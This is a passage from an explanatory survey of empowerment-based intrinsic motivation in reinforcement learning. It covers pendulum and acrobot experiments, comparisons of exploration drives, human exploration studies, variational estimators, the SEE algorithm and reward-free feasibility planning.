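The experiments used three simulated machines. The first was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in one go, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. With a horizon of three steps and five possible torques, the agent compared 125 action sequences for each state. It swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced, following nearly the same path as a controller optimised for that task by dynamic programming. The second was a bicycle that counted as fallen once it leaned more than 12 degrees. The agent kept it upright for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles and speeds, and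 many of its failures began in positions from which no rider could have recovered.

The acrobot, a two-link model of a gymnast with a motor only at the hips, swung up into a handstand and held it. Full force in either direction was too crude for balancing, so Jung and colleagues added a third action, a controller they had derived for the handstand position. This controller works only very close to the handstand and cannot perform the swing-up, but adding it built some knowledge of the target into the agent's available actions.

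In a further experiment, on the pendulum alone, the agent started without a model and learned one as it acted. It used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that fits smooth functions to data and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Each pair of state variable and action had its own regression, ten in total, which predicted how the action would change the variable. To predict three steps ahead, the agent used the mean of each prediction as the starting point for the next. It retrained the model in batches every ten steps, and the pendulum was reset to hanging straight down every 500 steps.

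Jung and colleagues compared this agent with RMAX, a well-known algorithm that also learns a model but uses a reward. RMAX received a penalty of 1 for every step on which the pendulum was not close to upright and still. It divides the state space into a grid and assigns unvisited cells a higher value than the goal, so it explores almost the whole grid before its behavior settles.

| Learner | Episodes until behaviour settled |
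|---|---|
| Empowerment | 3 |
| RMAX, grid size 25 | 23 |
| RMAX, grid size 50 | 60 |
| RMAX, grid size 75 | 117 |
| RMAX, grid size 100 | 165 |

The empowerment agent reached the upright region after about 250 steps of its first episode, while RMAX on the coarsest grid took more than ten times as long. Once both had settled, RMAX did somewhat better on the cost function, as expected, since only RMAX was designed to minimise it.

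The speed is impressive, but empowerment does not explain all of it, because the two agents learned different kinds of model. The empowerment agent used Gaussian processes, which generalise from one state to its neighbours, while RMAX used a grid, in which each cell has to be learned separately. Jung and colleagues chose the grid because the cost is the same everywhere except in a tiny region around the goal, so a smooth regression would soon predict with high confidence that there was no goal. RMAX could still have learned the transitions by regression and only the cost on a grid, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the gap came from the objective. The researchers also set the horizon and the amount of simulated noise for each machine by trial and error, which is a modest form of task-specific design.

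### The circularity

An agent that explores by empowerment has to compute empowerment from the model it is trying to improve. If the agent has not yet learned to model a place, the empowerment it computes for that place is unreliable, but it still uses that value to decide whether to go there.

Suppose the vacuum has often waited in the hall but has never tried to drive, and its model gives an untried action even odds of ending in either room. It then estimates its one-step empowerment at 0.32 bits, but the true value is 0.76. If it has tried neither action, the model predicts the same outcomes for both, so the estimate is zero, the same as for a dead state.

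Jung and colleagues' model has the same tendency. Its predictions for an unfamiliar region are very uncertain, and the empowerment calculation treats that uncertainty as if it were noise in the world. The predicted outcomes of different actions then overlap, so the region seems to offer little control.

An agent with too little experience can also overestimate its empowerment. The trapdoor from the previous section drops the agent into one of 13 cells at random whatever it does, so the true empowerment there is zero. An agent that tries each of its five actions once has about a 42% chance of landing in five different cells. If it does, a model based only on counts of observed transitions would treat each action as leading reliably to a different cell and put empowerment at 2.32 bits.

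Overestimating a state's empowerment does less damage than underestimating it, because a high estimate attracts the agent, which tries the actions again and discovers the error. An estimate that is too low keeps the agent away, so it never collects the data that would correct it. An empowerment maximiser can therefore settle in the best state it knows without ever trying a nearby door that might lead to a better one.

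Jung and colleagues dealt with this by rewarding doubt. If $c$ is the computed empowerment of the state an action leads to, the agent ranks the action by

$$\tilde{c} = c + u\,(\log N_n - c)$$

where $u$ runs from 0 for a confident prediction to 1 for a completely uncertain one, and $N_n$ is the number of action sequences. A wholly uncertain action therefore gets the highest empowerment that is mathematically possible, which for the pendulum is $\log_2 125$, or about 7 bits. As the model improves, $u$ shrinks and the real empowerment values take over.

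This combines curiosity and empowerment, with curiosity dominating at first. Curiosity suits the early stage because it depends on what the model has yet to learn, whereas empowerment depends on what the model already contains. Once the agent has nothing left to learn, empowerment still gives it a reason to hold the pendulum upright.

The bonus only partly solves the problem, because it applies only to the agent's next step and only where the model's estimated uncertainty is high. Jung and colleagues describe "gateways", places that open up a new part of the world, such as a spot where a taxi can pick up a passenger. Empowerment usually detects a gateway only if it lies within the horizon, and none of their three machines had a gateway. A transition model fitted by smooth regression to an ordinary stretch of wall might well predict, with confidence, that the next stretch is also wall, even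 if it contained a door. The same needle-in-a-haystack problem ruled out regression for the cost function.

### Which drive builds the best model?

It was unclear for years which intrinsic drive produced the most useful world model, because studies tested only a few drives and used different learning algorithms. Keller and colleagues tested 24 drives in one system, DreamerV3, which trains a world model on recorded experience and trains policies on 15-step trajectories simulated by the model. They changed the drive and kept the rest of the learning system as similar as they could. The drive could affect the model only through the experience it led the agent to collect. They also used the environments' task rewards to train a separate predictor for later use, but prevented that training from changing the world model or the exploration.

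They then judged each model by how well an agent could learn tasks with it. In "zero-shot" tests, a new policy trained inside the model without practising the task. In "few-shot" tests, the agent kept the model and its recorded experience, started a fresh policy, and practised for a limited number of steps. The tests covered 25 simulated movement tasks, a two-legged walker that explored under the standing task and then had to walk and run, a robot arm in a kitchen, and Craftax Classic, a Minecraft-like game about gathering materials to make tools. They also tried three ways for the model to represent what the agent senses, including reconstructing the full image and predicting a compressed version of the next one.

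Keller and colleagues sort the drives into three families. They rank all 24 drives in six settings, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best, and each family's summary score is the average for its four strongest members.

| Family | Number of drives | What the agent seeks | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 9 | Predictions that fail, disagree or improve | 83 |
| Entropy | 4 | States unlike those it has already visited | 65 |
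| Competence | 11 | Outcomes that its actions or skills reliably tell apart | 53 |

Picking the best four members of each family favors large families and gives no advantage to entropy, which had only four. Competence came last even though it had the most candidates.

On the movement tasks, when the agent sensed its joints directly, many drives produced models as good for the task as one trained with its reward. In Craftax, where the agent saw only images, the best drive reached 51% of the reward-trained score, and many entropy and competence drives were no better than random exploration. Never Give Up, a curiosity method that multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime, had the best few-shot result there. After 500,000 steps of practice, its agent scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million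 steps to catch up.

That sixfold saving excludes the five million steps of earlier exploration. For a single task, training with the reward from the start would have taken fewer steps. Exploration without a reward is worthwhile when the agent reuses one model for several tasks, as Jin and colleagues' protocol assumes.

Elaborate curiosity methods often did no better than simple ones. Keller and colleagues averaged the few-shot gains over nine settings, as a percentage of a reward-trained agent's score. The average gain was 17.7% for plain prediction error, 19.8% for Plan2Explore's disagreement and 23.8% for Never Give Up. CIG, a more refined relative of disagreement, gained only 10.7%. Proto-RL, an entropy method, gained more than any of these, at 25.8%, although curiosity methods led as a family. In the kitchen, no drive produced a model that let the agent open the hinged cabinet.

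In Craftax, training the agent longer in a frozen world model improved its first attempt at the task up to a point, but made it slower to improve once it returned to the real game. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model predicted familiar situations well but predicted the transitions needed for further progress badly, so the policy became committed to the familiar part of the game. Planners can exploit a model's errors in worse ways, which matters for reward hacking as well as for learning.

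These results do not fairly test empowerment as the previous section defined it. Four of the eleven competence drives are called empowerment, but two of them do not maximise over actions, and all four cover only a single step, which is too short to distinguish a tiny room from an open field. Keller and colleagues also suspect that competence drives perform worse with images because they rely on approximate estimates of mutual information, which become harder to make as observations get richer. The safest conclusion is that today's practical approximations of empowerment are poor guides for collecting experience, as the circularity would lead one to expect.

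### What people do without a score

People explore well without a score, so their behaviour may show which drive works for exploration. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) had 26 children and 24 adults play a version of Crafter, the game that Craftax Classic reimplements, for up to 20 minutes. The players learned the controls but were not told of any goal. On every measure, adults explored better than agents trained on curiosity or entropy, and the agents needed over a hundred times as many steps to reach similar performance.

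Players who discovered more of the game also had higher empowerment and higher entropy, meaning they had visited a wider variety of states. Information gain was not linked to discovery, possibly because a player can gain a lot of new information by trying useless actions everywhere. Entropy rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues therefore suggest that an artificial agent should seek variety early and control later, which is roughly the order that Jung and colleagues' bonus produces.

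The link with empowerment is weaker evidence than it looks. Lidayan and colleagues calculated each player's empowerment from the transitions that player had experienced, treated anything untried as uncontrollable, and added up the values over all states. A player who has seen more of the game will therefore tend to have a higher total, whatever the motive for exploring. Lidayan and colleagues did not train any agent on empowerment, so the suggested schedule remains untested.

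Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, designed an experiment to separate control from variety. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turn one star into another. One always produced stars of the same size. Another produced big, medium and small stars at random. The third also produced all three sizes, but the size of the slot determined the size of the star, so only this machine offered both variety and control.

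When asked for an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the right slot on the third machine. Guessing among the machines would be right 33% of the time. Both groups extended the pattern to hats of different sizes and to bright and dim light bulbs. In a follow-up with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine let the user control either size or brightness while the other varied at random. Both groups usually picked the machine that controlled the feature they needed.

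Yiu and colleagues take this as support for the broader claim that learning an accurate causal model increases an agent's empowerment, and that pursuing empowerment leads it to a more accurate causal model. They favour an account of causation in which X causes Y if changing X would change Y. Looking for causes then means looking for actions that reliably make a difference, which is what empowerment measures.

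The claim that causal knowledge can increase control is sound. Someone who learns how a light switch is wired goes from 0 bits of empowerment to 1. The converse, that gaining control means gaining causal knowledge, is less certain, because an agent can also raise its empowerment by walking to a better-connected room without learning anything. An agent can also know a lot about causes it will never control, such as the moon's effect on the tides. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that the standard mathematics of causal models and of reinforcement learning does not yet capture the connection between knowledge and control, and they call for a formal link between the two frameworks.

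Their experiment also doesn't show why people chose the controllable machine. When someone asks for a particular star, that machine is the right tool for making it. The closest thing to a reward-free choice came when participants were asked which machine they would keep to play with. Most adults (59%) still chose the one with variety and control, but the children's choices were spread about evenly across all three. Older studies of infants offer better evidence of a drive for control. Babies as young as three months kicked to move a mobile tied to one foot by a ribbon, and kept kicking when they had almost stopped looking at it. In a related study, babies smiled and cooed when their own movements produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did.

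People also have to decide how detailed a model to build. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) measure empowerment over changes to the agent's own model instead of changes to the world, the kind of control that Zhou and colleagues recommended. They gave 70 people a causal puzzle about flasks in which finer readings were noisier. Participants chose the medium level of detail most often, 43% of the time, and those who used it more tended to achieve more of their goals. Empowerment over the model predicted the choice of detail better than information gain did, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask people would manipulate. This suggests one way around the circularity, because valuing a more capable model gives an agent a reason to learn that ordinary empowerment does not.

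### Must a capable agent have a world model?

*General Agents Need World Models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) shows that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody built one into it. Someone who observes only the agent's behavior can recover the environment's transition probabilities. This is the nearest thing to a proof that control and knowledge go together, though it concerns goals rather than empowerment.

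We can recover an agent's world model by offering it choices between goals. To estimate how often the vacuum clears the threshold when it drives, for example, we let it choose between succeeding at most $k$ times in 100 attempts and succeeding more than $k$ times. A competent agent pursues the likelier goal, so if its choice switches when $k$ is near 90, we can infer that the probability is about 0.9. The longer the goals an agent can handle and the less often it fails, the more accurate the recovered model must be. An agent that is good only at goals one step away need not have a model.

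The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them fully, that the rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The two-room flat violates the last condition, because a vacuum whose battery runs out in the kitchen cannot leave. Exploration experiments usually avoid this problem by resetting the environment. Jung and colleagues reset the pendulum every 500 steps, and a Crafter player who dies restarts in a new world. A robot that nobody rescues cannot learn about fatal mistakes by making them, whichever drive it follows.

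## How is empowerment estimated and maximised in large environments?

The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm works through every action sequence and every outcome, which is feasible for a robot vacuum in a two-room flat but not for an agent with a camera. Even a black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels can take $2^{400}$ forms, and the computation required grows with the square of that number, as Mohamed and Rezende (2015) calculate in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers have therefore replaced the exact calculation with neural networks trained on samples of experience.

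### A guessing game

Suppose the vacuum starts in the hall and chooses either to wait or to drive. An observer sees only which room it ends up in and has to guess which it chose. If the room reveals the action, the vacuum's choice affected where it ended up, so it had control. The vacuum had no control if the observer can do no better than chance.

Because mutual information is symmetric, we can write it in terms of uncertainty about the action instead of the outcome:

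$$I(A;S'|s) = H(A|s) - H(A|S',s)$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the robot's choice is beforehand. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the outcome. It depends on $p(a|s,s')$, the true probability of each action given the outcome, which the agent doesn't know. The agent can, however, train a network to produce a guess, $q(a|s,s')$. Imperfect guesses can only make the remaining uncertainty look larger than it is, so

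$$I(A;S'|s) \ge H(A|s) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(a|s,s')]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the actions taken and the outcomes that follow. This is the variational lower bound. Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, derive the exact shortfall. It is the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between $p$ and $q$, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the guesses are perfect.

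If the vacuum waits and drives equally often, its choice has an entropy of 1 bit. An observer who finds it in the kitchen knows that it drove. An observer who finds it in the hall should assign a 91% probability to waiting, because one drive in ten fails. With these guesses, the bound equals the true mutual information, 0.76 bits. The bound falls to 0.66 bits if the observer assigns only 70% to waiting, and to zero if the observer ignores the outcome.

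During training, the guesser learns from recorded experience, and the mix of actions shifts towards those the guesser can identify. Both changes bring the bound closer to the maximum that defines empowerment. The agent can act and record what happens, so it never has to calculate a transition probability. However, a low estimate may mean either that the agent has little control or that the guesser is poor.

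### Methods that worked on small problems

Mohamed and Rezende, then at Google DeepMind, used this bound to estimate empowerment directly from images. Their guesser reconstructs a sequence of five actions from the first and last images. Another network learns to output a state's empowerment in one pass, so the agent does not have to repeat the optimisation every time it considers a move. In rooms of at most 400 locations, their estimates were highest in the same places as the exact values. In a maze that was filling with lava, the agent survived by building a wall across the entrance to a corridor.

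They did not use a world model because accurate ones were hard to learn, and the model-based versions they tried were less efficient. Karl and colleagues instead trained a differentiable model, which lets a program calculate how a small change in an action would alter the predicted outcome. They could then adjust the policy to increase its total empowerment along imagined trajectories. Their agent calculated only one-step empowerment at each point, but in the two tasks where they compared the approaches, adding up these values along a trajectory produced much the same behaviour as measuring empowerment over five or ten steps.

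A simulated two-legged robot learned to balance using a model learned from its own sensor readings. Its empowerment was low once it fell, because moving its legs then affected nothing else. In another experiment, four balls shared a box, each with its own controls and 40 laser range readings. The balls kept away from the walls, as expected, but also moved closer together, because a ball's movements change its readings more when another ball is near. The sensor affected the behaviour, as it did in the experiment with the pushable box.

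Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, objected that estimates from variational bounds are often biased and unstable and need a lot of data. Their alternative, Latent-GCE, has no guesser. It trains networks to translate action sequences and observations into codes related by a simple equation:

$$\text{outcome code} = G(s) \times \text{action code} + \text{noise}$$

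Here $G(s)$ is a table of numbers that depends on the starting state. Engineers know how to calculate the capacity of such a channel when the noise follows a bell curve. The calculation first splits the possible actions into independent directions, each with a strength $\sigma_i$ that measures how much it moves the outcome. It then divides a fixed budget of effort $P$ among them:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\sum p_i \le P} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2(1+\sigma_i p_i)$$

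This procedure is called water-filling. For two directions with strengths 4 and 1 and a budget of 1, splitting the budget equally gives 1.08 bits, while giving 0.875 of it to the stronger direction gives the maximum of 1.17 bits. If the budget were below 0.75, the weaker direction would get nothing.

Zhao and colleagues tested their method, Latent-GCE, against two methods that use variational bounds, one by Mohamed and Rezende and the other by Karl and colleagues. All three kept a ball near the centre of a box, but only Latent-GCE consistently balanced a pendulum. It also worked from images of the pendulum and kept Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, standing, though there the only comparison was with random actions. Their estimator can be unbiased, as they claim, only to the extent that the simple equation fits the real dynamics.

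Water-filling can also work with a dynamics model that a designer supplies. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) builds it into a controller. Earlier controllers of this type varied the agent's actions around an average of zero, but in this one the average action sequence can also change the capacity.

These methods scaled poorly to larger problems partly because they measure control over fixed action sequences. As the horizon grows, the guesser has to reconstruct longer sequences, and different sequences often lead to the same place. Latent-GCE avoids the guessing but needs data on many action sequences from the most empowered states, which are harder to cover in a complicated environment. Exploring by empowerment is also circular, which adds to the difficulty.

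### From action sequences to skills

One remedy is to have the observer guess which skill the agent is following instead of each movement. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) proposed the mutual information between skills, which it calls options, and final states as the objective for agents that learn without a reward. The agent draws a label $z$ and follows the corresponding policy, and the observer tries to infer $z$ from the final state. The bound keeps the same form, with $z$ in place of the action sequence. Because a skill can react to what happens along the way, the vacuum's rule "drive until you are in the kitchen" counts as one choice however many attempts it takes.

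Most skill discovery methods use some version of this game. They reward a policy for reaching states that reveal which skill it was following, so the skills gradually spread out until a classifier can tell them apart.

Long horizons remain difficult even with skills. In 2023, Andrew Levy and colleagues proposed hierarchical empowerment, which calculates empowerment over a short horizon and then treats the resulting skills as the actions of a higher level. If each first-level skill lasts ten steps and each higher-level skill uses ten skills from the level below, two levels cover 100 steps and three cover 1,000.

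Another obstacle is the amount of experience required. To measure how diverse a set of skills is from one state, an agent has to run many of them from that state. To find the best set, it must repeat this for many candidate sets and many states. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2024) describes a leading method that may test thousands of versions of a policy, each with one network parameter slightly changed. Only a simulator can supply that many trials between updates.

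Latent-predictive empowerment replaces most of those trials with predictions from a simpler model. The model does not predict the next image. It predicts only a short code $L$ for the state in which an action sequence will end. The method scores a set of skills by

$$J = I(Z;L) - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(l|a)\,\|\,p(l|s_n)\big)\big]$$

The first term is large when different skills lead to different predicted codes. Alone, it could count "north, east" and "east, north" as two outcomes even though they end in the same cell. The second term compares the code predicted from the actions, $p(l|a)$, with a code computed from the state actually reached, $p(l|s_n)$. If two action sequences have different predicted codes but end in the same cell, that cell's code cannot match both, so the score falls. The agent can estimate the first term from its own predictions and most of the second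 from stored experience.

Levy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the same set of skills maximises both this score and the mutual information it replaces. They also report that their method learned sets of skills about as large as those of the leading method with a simulator, including in highly random worlds. However, they focus on measuring empowerment and don't address how to move an agent to where it is higher.

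### Why skill discovery is not empowerment maximisation

Skill discovery usually starts from a fixed state, or small variations on one, and makes the behaviours available from there as distinguishable as possible. An agent that starts in the corner of a grid would learn to reach every cell within its horizon, but would have no incentive to find out whether starting in the middle would give it more skills.

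An empowerment maximiser has to answer that question. It needs a policy that visits states with high potential empowerment:

$$\pi_{\text{pot}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_t)\Big]$$

Maximising empowerment involves one optimisation inside another. To estimate the empowerment of one state, the agent must find the best set of skills from that state, and it needs an estimate for every state it might visit. Skill discovery solves only the inner problem of finding the skills, and usually for one state.

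Solving the inner problem is still useful because any set of skills gives a lower bound on potential empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues introduce an algorithm called Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), which uses the skills to measure how much an agent can do from a place and trains a second policy to find places where this measurement is high.

### How the two policies work together

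SEE represents each skill as a unit vector $z$. A skill policy chooses each action based on $z$, the state in which the skill began and the current state. A classifier takes a starting state $s_0$ and a later state $s_+$ and scores each possible skill. It is trained to identify which skill in a batch the agent actually followed.

The skill policy earns a reward at each state it reaches:

$$r = \log \frac{q(z|s_0,s')}{p(z)}$$

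This compares the classifier's probability for the true skill with that skill's probability before the agent moved. With four equally likely skills, a classifier that assigns 90% probability to the right one yields $\log_2(0.9/0.25)$, or 1.85 bits. If the classifier has learned nothing, it still assigns 25%, and the result is zero.

Reinforcement learning algorithms already learn a value function, which predicts the total reward a policy will collect from a given state. Ji and colleagues scale the total so that it becomes an average over future states, with later ones counting less. The value function then estimates empowerment without extra machinery, because

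$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[V(s_0;s_0,z)\big] \le \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0) \le \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)$$

where $V(s_0;s_0,z)$ is the value of starting skill $z$ in state $s_0$. The first inequality is the variational bound again, and the second follows from the definition of potential empowerment. In practice, the algorithm draws eight random skills, averages their predicted values and gives the result to the second policy as its reward.

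The two policies take turns within each episode. In the continuous environments, the empowerment-seeking policy acts for 100 steps, then the algorithm draws a skill and the skill policy acts for another 300. The agent therefore practises skills in the places the empowerment-seeking policy reaches, which improves the estimates where that policy uses them. As the estimates improve, the empowerment-seeking policy leads the agent to better places to practise.

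Ji and colleagues prove that if the classifier were always perfect, no round of improvement would reduce the mutual information from a fixed starting state. They acknowledge that this assumption fails in practice. Neural networks approximate both the classifier and the value function, and a value function that predicts too much reward can exceed the true empowerment. The lower bound is therefore guaranteed only for the ideal algorithm, and a trained agent's values are estimates of empowerment.

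### Results in four environments

SEE was tested in three continuous simulations and one game. Ant and AntSoccer have the same arena, four-legged robot and ball, but differ in what information the classifier receives. In BuilderBench, a gripper can push three cubes. Craftax-Classic is the Minecraft-like game used in the comparison of intrinsic drives.

| Environment | What the classifier sees | What the seeking policy does | What the skills do |
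|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 features of the robot and ball | Walks to the centre of the arena | Spread out in all directions |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | Walks up to the ball | Kick the ball in different directions |
| BuilderBench | The cubes' positions | Moves behind the cubes and stays there | Knock the cubes in different directions |
| Craftax-Classic | The inventory | Gathers materials and makes tools | Mine, build and make more tools |

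In the first three environments, Ji and colleagues also ran Latent-GCE and Mohamed and Rezende's method. Neither method produced much movement in Ant. In AntSoccer, the Latent-GCE agent sometimes reached the ball but then kicked it into a corner, where it is harder to control. In BuilderBench, agents trained with either method disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them. The estimates from Mohamed and Rezende's method were also very large early in training and remained unstable. These comparisons are fair evidence that the older methods scale badly, though Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code themselves because neither method had a complete public implementation.

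In Craftax-Classic, SEE completed 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps. Ji and colleagues report that the best earlier intrinsically motivated exploration method completed about 5.5 after the same amount of training. The SEE agent built shelters early in training and learned to fight or avoid enemies.

The lead over earlier methods is less clear than these figures suggest. To train the classifier, the researchers copied the game at the moment when the agent switched policies and ran fresh skills from the copy. This added about 0.9 simulator steps for every step counted, so the agent used nearly twice as much simulated experience as the headline figure indicates. The method also still depends on a simulator, because a physical robot can't restart from a saved state, and Levy and colleagues wanted to remove that dependence.

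Showing the classifier only the inventory also helped, because many achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, change the inventory. The classifier therefore steers the agent towards these achievements without being given a list of them.

A further test makes it harder to credit empowerment for the whole result, because the version that did best in the game had the objective furthest from empowerment. The proper reward subtracts a term based on the scores of other skills, so the agent is rewarded only when its skill stands out from them. Without this subtraction, the reward grows as the agent travels further in its skill's direction, as measured by the classifier's network, so the agent explores more. SEE omits the subtraction at first and phases it in during training. When Ji and colleagues left it out throughout, the agent completed more than nine achievements, but its value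 function no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. When they used it from the start, the agent completed far fewer.

### Which design choices mattered

Alternating between the policies proved important. When Ji and colleagues instead trained them separately from the same starting state, the skills were still meaningful, but the seeking policy no longer reliably reached the centre in Ant or the cubes in BuilderBench. Learning good skills at the starting state evidently does not give an agent enough information about how much it could do elsewhere.

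The form of the classifier mattered too. SEE scores a skill by how well its direction matches the change between two learned codes:

$$f(s,s_+,z) = \frac{z \cdot \big(\phi(s_+) - \phi(s)\big)}{\tau}$$

The network $\phi$ turns a state into a code, and $\tau$ is a fixed scaling number. A skill scores well only if the agent moves consistently in one direction through the space of codes. A more flexible classifier could use any pattern across the two states. In AntSoccer, the flexible version visited 280 of the arena's 576 cells, compared with 539 for the standard version, and its skills barely moved the ball. In Ant, it produced higher empowerment estimates but worse behaviour, because its classifier can pick up tiny differences between movements. Ji and colleagues therefore judge agents by their behaviour, such as how close the robot gets to the ball, rather than by their estimated empowerment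 in bits.

They also compared two ways of choosing the classifier's starting state. The definition of empowerment requires the exact state where the skill began. Using that state worked best in Craftax-Classic, but in Ant the classifier overfitted and the seeking policy produced little movement. So for the continuous environments they let the classifier start from any state along the trajectory, which gives it more varied examples but departs from the definition. When they used this version in Craftax-Classic, the agent still completed many achievements, but its empowerment estimate collapsed.

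SEE is a practical method that is adjusted for each kind of environment, so it is some way from the universal formula that Klyubin and colleagues had in mind. But unlike earlier methods, it produces agents that find useful places in fairly complicated worlds and can then do a variety of things from them.

### Where the most empowered states are

Earlier experiments suggested that an agent with perfect estimates of empowerment would go to well-connected places, but the evidence consisted of correlations in small environments. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove a version of this claim that also covers random outcomes.

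From any state, an agent can produce a range of probability distributions over its future states, depending on its policy. Call this range $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$. The theorem states that

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \min_q \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s_0)} D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Potential empowerment is the radius of the smallest ball that contains every distribution the agent can produce, with distance measured by KL divergence. For one step on the open grid, the centre of the ball is the uniform distribution over the five cells the agent can reach. Reaching one of those cells with certainty gives a distribution $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits, from the centre. The best skills all produce distributions on the surface of the ball, so their outcomes are as distinctive as the environment allows.

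The centre in this sense can differ from the physical centre. In one grid, the agent started at the bottom of a hallway, and a key at the top opened closed-off areas. An agent that maximised potential empowerment first fetched the key and then went to the middle of the room. In another grid, a wall with a narrow door divided the space. Empowerment was highest at the door when the horizon was long (a discount factor of 0.95). When the horizon was short (a factor of 0.5), the middle of each half also scored highly.

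A second result explains why doors attract the agent. Suppose an agent wants to reach a particular future state by trying skills from the same starting point until one succeeds. Potential empowerment equals the average reduction, on a logarithmic scale, in the number of attempts needed when the agent repeats the right skill instead of picking one at random each time. At a hub with four doors and a reliable skill for each, random choices need four attempts on average to reach a given room, while the right skill needs one, so the reduction is $\log_2 4 - \log_2 1$, or 2 bits. This hub is a gateway in Jung and colleagues' sense.

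The theory guarantees only a minimum for how well an agent in such a state can adapt to a later reward. If no kind of reward is more likely than another, and rewards are drawn on the scale the theorem fixes, the average reward of the best skill is at least about half the mutual information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Because this is only a lower bound, it does not imply that the more empowered of two states is the better one to start from.

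Ji and colleagues demonstrate this with a choice between two destinations and three. As a numerical example, suppose that from one state the agent can reliably reach either of two places, which gives 1 bit of empowerment. From another state it can aim for any of three places, but it reaches the target only 80% of the time and lands on each of the others 10% of the time, which gives 0.66 bits. Now give each place an independent random reward from a standard normal distribution and let the agent pick its best skill. Its average reward is 0.56 from the first state and 0.59 from the second. The second state is therefore better preparation for an unknown task, even though its empowerment is a third lower, because unreliability reduces mutual information sharply but reduces average reward only in proportion.

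### The gap between planning and scale

SEE learns by trial and error in a simulator and does not build a world model for planning. Each run in Ant took 500 million steps. If the arena changed, the agent would have to revise its estimates through new experience, as a Q-learner would.

Researchers have mostly shown planning with learned models and large-scale empowerment in separate systems. The closest attempts to combine a learned model with empowerment are limited. Karl and colleagues planned in a learned model, but only for tasks such as balancing. Latent-predictive empowerment uses a learned model to measure skills, but does not direct the agent towards better states. Keller and colleagues trained policies inside a world model of Craftax, but only with one-step empowerment. Combining model-based planning with large-scale empowerment could greatly reduce the real experience an agent needs,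 though the planner could exploit errors in the model.

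## How does an agent plan and choose goals with no reward function at all?

SEE still trains its policies by reinforcement learning, using a reward it computes itself. Computer scientist Thomas Ringstrom removes this internal reward too. His agent uses a world model to work out how likely a plan is to reach a goal without breaking a constraint. It then chooses between goals by how much reaching each one would change its empowerment.

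*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) presents the Self-Preserving Agent as a proof that an agent can plan and choose goals without a reward function. The agent has a simulated physiology that gets stuck in an absorbing state, in effect death, unless the agent keeps finding and carrying out policies that reach its goals. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) puts the planning method into a more general form that includes constraints.

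### Goals and constraints instead of rewards

Ringstrom and Schrater keep the states, actions and transition kernel of an ordinary MDP, but drop the reward function and the discount factor. They add two functions that return probabilities. The goal function $f_g(s,a)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ achieves the goal. The constraint function $f_c(s,a)$ is the probability that the action breaks no constraint, so 1 means the action is safe and 0 means it is certain to break a constraint.

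An attempt ends at the first success or the first violation, so an agent cannot succeed twice in the same attempt and its probability of success never exceeds 1. This avoids the problem of a footballer who earns a bonus for every touch of the ball and can collect more by touching it repeatedly.

The planner maximises feasibility, the probability of reaching the goal without a violation beforehand:

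$$\kappa(s) = \max_a \Big[ f_g f_c + (1-f_g)\, f_c \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\kappa(s') \Big]$$

Here $f_g$ and $f_c$ are short for $f_g(s,a)$ and $f_c(s,a)$. The first product is the chance that the action achieves the goal now without a violation. The second covers the case in which neither has happened yet, so the attempt continues from the next state. A Bellman equation defines a number for each state in terms of the states that follow it. Reinforcement learning uses one for the expected return. Ringstrom and Schrater call theirs option kernel Bellman equations, after a table of outcomes they calculate alongside the feasibility.

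### The bridge and the path

Suppose an agent on a river bank has to reach a hut on the other side. A bridge gets it there in one step, but in one crossing out of ten the agent falls into the water. A path around the river takes ten steps and is completely safe. The goal function is 1 at the hut and 0 everywhere else, and the constraint function is 0 in the water and 1 everywhere else.

| | Bridge | Path |
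|---|---|---|
| Steps to the hut | 1 | 10 |
| Feasibility | 0.9 | 1 |
| Expected return, with a reward of 1 at the hut and a discount factor of 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.599 |

The feasibility planner takes the path, while a reward maximiser with this discount factor takes the bridge, because nine extra steps would reduce its expected return more than a one-in-ten chance of falling would.

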